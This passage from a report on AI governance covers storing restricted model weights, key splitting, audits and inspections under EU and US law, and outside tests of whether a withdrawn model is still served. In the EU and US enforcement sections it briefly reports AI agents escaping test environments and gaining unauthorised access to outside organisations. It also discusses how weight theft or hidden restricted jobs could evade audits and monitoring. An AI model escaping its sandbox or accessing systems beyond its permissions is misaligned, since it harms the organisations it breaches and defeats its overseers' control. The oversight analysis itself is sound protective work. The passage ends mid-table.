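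An investigator may eventually need to run the stored model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, keeps data encrypted until it is inside the chip, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. Thiergart and colleagues use the term "weight enclave" for a larger system, an isolated group of machines in one building that runs only software staff have tested and signed. A physical limit restricts how fast data can leave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives.

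The speed limit slows theft even if the other defences fail. Two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to copy out over a link of 10 gigabits a second, but 185 days over a link of one megabit a second, which is still ample for text. A thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking those answers to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

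Better hardware would help. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most for AI security. Wider use of hardware enclaves came fourth, and developing a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that regulators should seek tamper-evident hardware, which reveals interference, instead of hardware that nobody can defeat. That is sensible for a chip that reports how much computing a company does, because the regulator can respond when it finds a broken seal. Tamper-evident hardware is also enough to protect a file's integrity, but it protects less well against theft, because by the time the custodian finds a broken seal on a drive of unencrypted weights, a copy may already be elsewhere.

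### RAND's security levels and where companies stand

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of protection that people in the field still use.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
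| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

For the last row, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft covers measures that take years to arrange, such as building shielded rooms and influencing chip design. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but leave open whether private employers can vet their staff well enough without government help.

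RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the approach to the know-how behind a model, with 44 kinds of attack and five levels of its own. This matters for a preservation order because the archive holds code, test reports and internal messages as well as weights. A thief could learn valuable methods from those documents without stealing the weights.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its position. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections, called ASL-3, that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report says these protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown hacking techniques. The risk report adds that no frontier developer, including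 Anthropic, can currently stop those attackers. Mowshowitz objects that weight security now matters too much for a company to leave state attackers out.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is more troubling for a preserved model than it sounds, because the people who would look after a stored copy inside the company are likely to count as such insiders. In the February report, the term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access.

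Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once models pass certain thresholds, such as being able to replace scarce experts in biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends controls that bind even a company's chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

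In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some other companies had committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment.

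A regulator that orders a company to keep a dangerous model should not assume that the company's ordinary systems could resist a hostile state. An offline copy can be safer, but only if the company removes the copies it no longer needs, because a thief could steal one of those instead. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

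### Splitting the key among five holders

Two-person approval usually depends on software, which an administrator might bypass. Splitting the key removes this weakness. The standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them are enough to recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the expression 7 + 3x + 2x². It works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

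| Holder | x | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Regulator | 2 | 21 | 10 |
| Court | 3 | 34 | 1 |
| Storage firm | 4 | 51 | 7 |
| University laboratory | 5 | 72 | 6 |

The secret is the value of the expression at x = 0. Multiplying the first three shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results gives 3×1 − 3×10 + 1×1 = −26. Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives the secret, 7. These multipliers work because they cancel everything except the secret. The 3x term contributes 3×3 − 3×6 + 9 = 0, and the 2x² term contributes 3×2 − 3×8 + 18 = 0.

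Other groups of three use other multipliers. Those for the regulator, the storage firm and the laboratory are 7, 6 and 10, so the sum is 7×10 + 6×7 + 10×6 = 172. Subtracting 165 leaves 7 again.

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the secret. For example, the company and the regulator can work out that the secret is the court's share plus 6, modulo 11. But the court's share could be any number from 0 to 10, so the secret could be too. The same argument applies to a real key, which is a number with up to 78 digits.

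With this arrangement, the two sides can't open the model without a third holder, even if they act together. The file stays readable if two holders lose their shares. When the last preservation duty ends, destroying any three shares makes the encrypted copy useless, provided that nobody has kept the full key or an unencrypted copy.

The method has two practical weaknesses. Whoever combines the shares has the whole key for a short time, so a hardware module should combine them and the holders should create a new key afterwards. A holder can also spoil the result by submitting a false share, and the basic method doesn't identify who did it. If the module records a hash of each share when it creates them, it can detect and reject a false one.

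### Choosing a custodian

Someone other than the key holders can store the file. The three obvious candidates have different strengths. The entries below are estimates.

| | Company | Independent third party | State body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Skilled staff and existing controls, but insiders know the systems | Can specialise in offline storage, but may lack experience with state attackers | Can use classified facilities if it has them, but is a prominent target |
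| Independence | Low, since the company gains from using or altering the model | High, if neither side can dismiss it or withhold its pay | Independent of the company, but may be a party to the dispute |
| Cost | Low, since the equipment exists | High, since someone must pay for secure rooms and staff | Moderate with a suitable facility, high without one |
| Speed of restoration | Hours or days | Days or weeks, unless it keeps suitable chips | Days to months, depending on chips and clearances |

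Restoration is slower outside the company because the model needs special hardware. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and running a conversation would take additional memory. A third party would have to buy or rent these chips, and renting them from a cloud company would put the weights back on a network that others control.

Software suppliers already deposit source code with independent escrow firms, which release it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. Few programs are as attractive to a hostile state as an advanced AI model, so an escrow firm would need much stronger defences to store model weights.

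State custody also has a partial precedent. Anthropic's February report lists versions of Claude for national security work that run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance. Facilities that can hold a model securely therefore exist. According to the same entry, Anthropic was not monitoring how people used those versions. If a government stored a restricted model on such a network, the company might be unable to tell whether an agency was using it.

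The order can limit the choice of custodian. Under the export controls of June 2026, giving Fable 5's weights to a custodian with foreign staff could have required a licence. A regulator that wants outside custody should permit the transfer in its order.

For a serious dispute, the best arrangement is probably to store an encrypted file with an independent custodian, keep a second copy in another building, and split the decryption key among institutions that do not answer to one another. Because the key is split, the custodian cannot run the model it stores. For a less dangerous model, a sealed copy at the company, with the key split in the same way, would cost less and still prevent secret use of that copy. Neither arrangement prevents the company from keeping an undeclared copy.

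### Testing the copy without using the model

Drives fail, people lose keys, and old software stops running on new machines. Suppose each of two copies has a 5% chance of becoming unreadable in any year, independently of the other. If nobody checks them for five years, the chance of losing both is about 5%. If someone checks every year and replaces a bad copy from the good one, that chance falls to about 1.2%.

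The simplest check is to read the encrypted file and compare its hash with the one originally recorded. The custodian can do this every month without the key, so the check creates no risk that anyone will use the model. But a matching hash does not show that the key holders can still decrypt the file, or that anyone still has the software to run the model. Testing this requires a full restoration, in which the key holders combine their shares, load the weights and send the model some requests.

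The first full test should take place before the company deletes its other copies, because nobody could repair a mistake in the backup afterwards. Later tests could be yearly, with an extra one before a hearing.

A full test does involve running the restricted model. An order to stop all use would forbid it unless the regulator had made an exception, and without limits the exception could become a way to keep using the model. The company and the regulator can prevent this by agreeing on the conditions in advance:

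- a fixed list of harmless prompts, with the model's original answers on file
- a machine with no network connection, running only the software needed for the test
- a cap on the length and number of answers
- witnesses from both sides
- a result that consists only of "match" or "no match" for each prompt
- removal of the weights from the machine afterwards, with an entry in the custody record

With 200 prompts and at most 500 tokens per answer, the model would produce no more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words. The company gains almost nothing from the exercise, because the witnesses choose no prompts on the day and take no answers away.

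Rounding can make the answers differ slightly from the originals even if the copy is perfect, so the testers should send one prompt at a time and use the original type of chip if they can. They should also agree beforehand on how much variation counts as a match, or the company and the regulator may argue about whether the stored model is the right one.

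## Record reviews, audits and inspections: what regulators may demand

Even when the archive is intact, someone from outside the company has to examine the files, question the people who kept them and look for omissions to establish whether the company obeyed the order. In a record review, the examiner checks compliance using documents and logs the company supplies. In an audit, the regulator or an independent third party conducts a structured examination against stated criteria. In an inspection, officials or their experts examine premises, equipment or running systems.

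| | Who chooses the evidence | Who examines it | Whether the company gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | The company, in answer to the regulator's questions | The regulator's staff | Yes, usually with days or weeks to answer |
| Audit | The auditor, within an agreed scope | The regulator or an independent firm | Yes, since the auditor needs accounts, passwords and appointments |
| Inspection | Officials, on the spot | Officials and their experts | Sometimes |

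A regulator can combine the methods, and will usually start with a record review because it costs least.

### Checking a withdrawal from the company's records

Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a model from all customers by noon on 1 March 2027, but lets the company keep testing it internally. The examiner first lists the facts to check from the order: the product names and versions it covers, who must lose access, the deadline and the exceptions. The examiner then asks for records that different departments keep for their own purposes.

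| Record | What it should show | What would contradict the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment changes | Engineers removed the model's name and aliases from the routing rules in every region before noon | A region with no change, or a later change that restored a route |
| Access logs | No customer's request reached the model after noon | Answers from the model under another product's name |
| Billing | No charges for use after noon | A charge for use on 2 March |
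| Compute schedules | The chips that had served the model went idle or took on other work | A customer-facing job that still loaded its weights |
| Customer notices | The company told every customer and reseller the date | A promise of continued access |

The examiner checks these records against each other and against the order. A company that secretly kept serving the model would have to falsify all of them consistently, including some kept by staff who don't know about the plan.

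For example, the access log for 2 March might be empty while the billing system shows charges for 2,400 requests from one reseller. This could be innocent, because resellers sometimes report their usage a day late. The examiner would ask when each request ran and obtain the reseller's own logs. If those logs also show that the requests ran on 2 March, either the company's access log is incomplete or the requests bypassed it.

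Regulators can make a similar comparison with the compute schedule. A company with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If its schedule lists 228,000 hours of work and 9,000 of repairs and idle time, the missing 3,000 hours equal 125 chips running all day. A two-terabyte model needs at least 11 chips, so the company could be running up to 11 unreported copies. Poor bookkeeping could also explain the gap. A a complete total would not prove compliance either, because an engineer can run the restricted model under the label of a permitted job.

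Records held by a supplier are harder for the AI company to edit than its own. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing and other business purposes, and Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight now. But each supplier's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out any data centre that the AI company owns.

The examiner might next interview the engineer on duty on 1 March, someone who sends the invoices, the account manager for the largest customer and a researcher who used the model. It helps to interview them separately and ask each the same factual questions, such as when they last saw the model answer a request and how they knew which model it was. If the engineer says there were no exceptions but the account manager remembers promising one customer access until the end of the month, the examiner can check that customer's emails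 and routing rules. A contradiction doesn't prove that anyone lied, because people misremember dates.

### How an audit goes further

An auditor starts from written criteria, such as "no outside account can reach any version of the model by any route". The auditor then selects evidence instead of accepting what the company offers. After the withdrawal in the example, an auditor could:

1. write searches of the deployment and access logs, and watch engineers run them
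2. draw a random sample of customer accounts from the billing system
3. follow each account from its contract, through the routing rules, to its last invoice
4. compare the compute schedule with the chips' own usage records
5. interview staff about how they carried out the withdrawal, and compare their answers with the written procedure
6. show the company the draft findings so that it can correct factual errors

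If 50 of the company's 5,000 customer accounts can still reach the model, a random sample of 100 accounts has about a 36% chance of missing all of them. With a sample of 300, the chance falls below 5%. The regulator can't calculate this chance if the company picks the sample.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, warns that an audit can be right about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Such companies run internal research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and sometimes copies in a customer's own data centre. An auditor who confirms that the public product is gone may miss all of these. The finding can also go out of date within days if someone restores access to the model. The paper therefore calls for automatic monitoring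 between audits, and certificates that lapse when the facts behind them change.

They also recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company denies access without a good reason, as auditing standards in other fields already provide. Without this rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

### What inspectors would do on site

An inspection lets officials watch the systems running. In the same example, they could proceed as follows:

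1. Show their legal authority and tell the company to stop all automatic deletion.
2. Copy the routing rules and the job scheduler's history, which lists the programs that ran on the company's chips.
3. List the customer-facing jobs now running, and compare hashes of the weights they have loaded with the hash of the archived model.
4. Compare the live access and billing records with the copies that the company supplied earlier, and check the customer notices in the sales team's files.
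5. Question staff whom the company did not suggest, before they can agree on an account.
6. Write down everything they did, so that nobody can later blame them for a change.

A matching hash in the third step would be strong evidence of a breach, but a mismatch would not clear the company, which might be running a converted copy.

Surprise inspections are less useful for checking which computing jobs are running than for inspecting a factory, because an engineer can stop a job remotely before inspectors can check it. However, the scheduler normally records when each job ends, so the operator would have to explain a job that stopped within minutes of the inspectors' arrival. Surprise is more useful for physical checks of chips and power, because nobody can remove the hardware that quickly.

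### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU's AI Office has been able to use formal powers against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Three articles of the AI Act contain them:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model and lets the Commission request access to it, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

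The text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows an evaluation if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. An official checking a withdrawal would therefore normally have to review records first and explain why they were insufficient.

Under Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a company that refuses documents or access, or ignores a measure under Article 93, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing documents or access, but Article 101 sets no separate limit for those refusals.

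The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the details of access. Under Article 2, the Commission may ask for access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. The access can extend to every level that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a company cannot satisfy the request with a connection too slow for testing.

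An examiner checking a withdrawal may find access to the hosting infrastructure more useful than access to the weights, because it can show which machines have the model loaded. But the power concerns access to a particular model, so it works best for machines the company has declared. The examiner would still need Article 91 to obtain invoices and customer notices.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require the company to disable any logging that could record the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the company could read the examiners' test questions and prepare the model for them. But if logging stops for three days, nobody can say who else used a restricted model during that time. The regulation does not require a substitute record. Examiners could solve the problem by keeping their own log, sending its hash to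 a timestamping service each day, and releasing the log when the evaluation ends.

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as stopping a company from making a model available in the EU. The Commission must find that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. It must also have prima facie evidence of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish one if nobody rebutted it. Such an order could arrive before anyone has examined the model thoroughly, which makes early preservation more important.

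Evidence may also matter for years after a breach, because the regulation gives the Commission five years from the day a continuing breach ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a company secretly served a withdrawn model until 1 June 2027, the Commission could fine it until June 2032, or until June 2037 if it kept investigating. Court proceedings would extend the deadline further. The AI Act's minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems is much shorter, at six months.

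### Whether European officials may enter a building

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor Regulation 2026/1755 gives officials a right to enter a company's premises. "Access to the infrastructure" means the company must let examiners into its systems, which it can do over a network connection.

EU product-safety law goes further, because Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 requires member states to let their market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, inspect sites unannounced, enter business premises to find evidence, and buy products under a false identity to take them apart. The AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems, the products that companies build around models, and lets authorities carry out some of these checks remotely.

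The AI Office can use the same route when a company builds a system on its own model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. The July 2026 omnibus left Article 92 unchanged but strengthened the powers over systems, partly through the daily penalty payments, which also cover inspections. Christoph wrote in May that the proposed omnibus would make the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built on a company's own model and of those built into very large platforms.

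The office's power to inspect depends on whether it is investigating a chatbot as a system or its underlying model. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of a model under Article 93, the company could object that an inspection of its chatbot was a pretext for checking compliance with that order. No court has decided that question.

Article 69 of the Digital Services Act also lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, which have included ChatGPT since August 2026. The inspection must concern the company's duties under that act, so the Commission could not use it solely to check a withdrawal under the AI Act.

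Geography limits all these powers. If a company has an office in Dublin but keeps its servers in Oregon, EU officials have no authority to enter the premises where the servers are. Remote access backed by fines is then more useful to them than a right to enter the Dublin office.

### The first requests of August 2026

The European Commission says the AI Office's first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which it supplements with formal powers when talking is not enough.

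The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

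Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

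In October Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office had judged insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those of August, so these may have been the same requests.

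Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Legal experts asked the same question in September, after Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

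A similar doubt could arise if a company takes a model off the market but still runs it in its laboratory. The company might argue that the AI Office no longer has any authority over the model. The office could answer that the model did reach the market, and that confirming its withdrawal requires checking where it still runs.

All of this was record review, in which regulators asked companies to describe their own practices. None of the published accounts mentions an evaluation under Article 92 or a check on a withdrawal. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

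### American powers and the autumn subpoenas

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department investigate exports by inspecting a company's records, compelling sworn testimony by subpoena, and inspecting or seizing controlled items. After the order of June 2026, the department could have asked Anthropic for the access logs of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, checked them against personnel records to identify foreign persons who had accessed the models, and questioned those people.

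The department's best-known method is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer before the department grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The official confirms that the buyer is genuine, the item is where it should be, and the buyer uses it as the licence allows. This works fairly well for servers, but finding a weights file at the licensed site doesn't show whether someone also copied it elsewhere. The check would also have been of little use for much of the June order, because the order restricted foreign employees inside the United States as well as shipments abroad.

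On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to question senior executives and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). California's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI that autumn over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

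A subpoena is stronger than a request because a court can order a company to obey it. But the company's lawyers still search the files and decide which documents the subpoena covers. The planned testimony could matter more, since executives would have to explain under oath any gap between the safety documents and the marketing. The published accounts do not connect either investigation with the June restriction order.

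The SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was still a proposal on 4 December 2026, and if it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

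Resident evaluators would let the regulator choose which evidence to examine, instead of relying on what the company selects. An official who works on site with access to the company's systems could notice a restricted model in the job list without having to know what to ask for. American nuclear regulators already keep resident inspectors at power plants. However, people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, so the evaluators would need to rotate.

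### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
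| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, sampled logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence, and practice that departs from policy | Anything outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Tampered monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
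| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Even small hidden jobs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach.

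AAL-4 needs tools that do not yet exist in a reliable form. Its auditors assume that the company is well funded and trying to deceive them, so they cannot trust its logs, software or even chips. They would need chips that let them verify what is running, and logging software with a mathematical proof of correctness. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams with no shared dependencies would do the work, probably with government support and security clearances. Brundage and colleagues thought this might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

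A company under a restriction order could easily hide that it is still running the restricted model. At the company with 10,000 chips, running one copy takes only 11, or about 0.1 per cent of its chips. AAL-3 could detect a large undisclosed training run, but only AAL-4 is meant to find hidden jobs that small. No audit available today can therefore rule out that a determined company is still using a model it was told to stop using.

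The lower levels are still useful, since many breaches would probably be accidents, such as a forgotten alias or a reseller who never received the notice. AAL-2 is designed to find that kind of mistake, but it is too slow for a short order. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so even a three-week AAL-1 audit begun on the first evening would have finished after the order ended. A regulator who wants an audit of a short restriction has to arrange the auditor, the access and the criteria before issuing the order.

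### Trade secrets, independence and the right to silence

Companies object that examiners could leak their most valuable property. European rules partly address this concern. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. If the Commission later opens a case against another company, it removes business secrets from the documents it discloses, and only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted file. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also describe an enclave that hides the model from the examiners and the examiners' questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested it, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses.

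The objection is stronger when examiners want to study a model's abilities than when they want to check whether it is still running. Routing rules, job lists, invoices and a hash are usually enough to check whether it is running, and a thief could not rebuild the weights from them. If a foreign examiner does need the weights, an export order would have to permit the transfer, as it would for a custodian with foreign staff.

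Independence is harder to secure, because few people understand these systems and many of those who do have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and, at the higher levels, payment from a source other than the company. In other fields, a common warning sign is a single client that supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that figure with so few frontier companies to audit.

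The EU's rules are looser. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify them. The company can raise concerns about the choice of expert.

An examiner may also need to be independent of the regulator. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the accusation, imposed the restriction and negotiated its removal. If department staff had reported that Anthropic had broken the order, the company could have said the department was defending its decision. A report from an auditor whom neither side could dismiss would have been more convincing.

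An honest answer to an examiner can also expose the company or an employee to punishment. In the EU, *Orkem v Commission* (1989) established that a company under investigation for breaking competition law must hand over documents and answer factual questions, but need not admit the infringement. A regulator is therefore on safer ground asking "On what date did you remove this route?" than "Why did you break the order?" In the United States, a company has no right to silence, and under *Braswell v. United States* (1988) an employee who keeps its records cannot withhold them because they are personally incriminating. The employee can still refuse to testify about their own conduct. Since a wilful breach of export controls is a crime, the engineer who knows most about a breach may say little, and the examiner would then have to rely on the logs.

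The EU is also short of staff for audits. If all 36 people in its evaluation unit did nothing but audits, in teams of six that took six months on each, they could complete 12 a year. The copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. For now, the office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

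A small office can also rely on reports from people who work on or use the models. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who sees a withdrawn model in the job list can report it the same day, and a business customer may notice that a supposedly withdrawn model still responds to requests. Either report could give the office's 36 people a particular server, account or date to ask about.

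## Testing from outside whether a restriction is in force

Anyone with an account can send a model prompts and study the answers, so outsiders can check, without the company's records or permission, whether some restrictions are in force. They can test whether a company is still serving a withdrawn model under another name by comparing the suspect service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. If a model stayed on the market but a regulator told the company to prevent it from doing something, they can send prompts the model should refuse and count how often it complies with them.

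### How a model's answers identify it

Asking a model its name is a poor test of which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave only the name of their family and developer. When asked for details such as their size, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

The distribution of a model's answers is a better clue, because different models assign different probabilities to the next token. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, one model may give 47 most often and another 53. A single answer proves little, but a few hundred form a recognisable pattern.

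Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test that compares two samples of answers:

1. The tester picks some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects ten answers to each prompt from a reference copy of the model, and ten from the service.
3. A program compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token.
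4. It adds the average number of matches within the reference sample to the average within the service's sample, then subtracts twice the average between the two samples.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and repeats the calculation, to see how often chance alone gives a result at least as large.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 14. The result is 20 + 20 − 2×14 = 12. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about 20 and the result would be close to 0. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

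In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. The test does not show why a service differs. The service might be running another model, or a quantised version of the right one, with each weight stored in fewer bits to save money.

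The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send the service 100 ordinary prompts and generate 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model. They score every answer by how unlikely that copy was to produce its tokens, then rank the service's answer among the 100 local ones. If the service runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so ranks clustered near one end mean that it is running something else.

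This test requires the weights, so most outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public. But it is less sensitive to formatting than model equality testing is. One service that seemed honest left out the space at the start of each answer, and that alone made model equality testing raise an alarm every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

### Three tests from 2026

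*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a test based on facts that a model only half knows. Most models agree on the height of Everest, and a model asked about something very obscure may give a different answer each time. Between these extremes are questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one that other models don't share. For example, it might always say that a minor river is 212 kilometres long when the true length is 187. The tester collects such questions through the developer's official API, asks them again to see how often the model contradicts itself, and then puts them to the suspect service.

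The test used 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the official model contradicted itself on about 3 of them. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be as high as 4.4%, or about 10 questions. The test flagged one resale platform that gave different answers to 13.4% of the questions, about 30. Another platform differed on 5.4%, about 12, which was too close to the limit to count.

Fang and colleagues checked 28 services on six resale platforms and found seven inconsistent with the official model. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude models. The researchers describe their method as screening and say establishing the cause of a mismatch would require more evidence.

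Two months later, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reduced the answers to a single word. Bruckner asked each model for a random number, a favourite colour, a coin flip and similar things in four languages, and recorded how often it gave each answer. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 100. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35. The study excluded models that always reason before answering, because reasoning changes the distribution of answers. This seriously limits the test's use to a regulator, since many of the most capable models work that way.

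A service might also use another model for only some of its answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. It measures how unlikely each answer would be from the model that the service claims to run. Honest companies use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less likely, so the test first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely and compares the total with the number that honest settings produce.

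The table gives the error rates of all five tests. They are not directly comparable, because each team tried to detect different changes.

| Test | What the tester needs | Differences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
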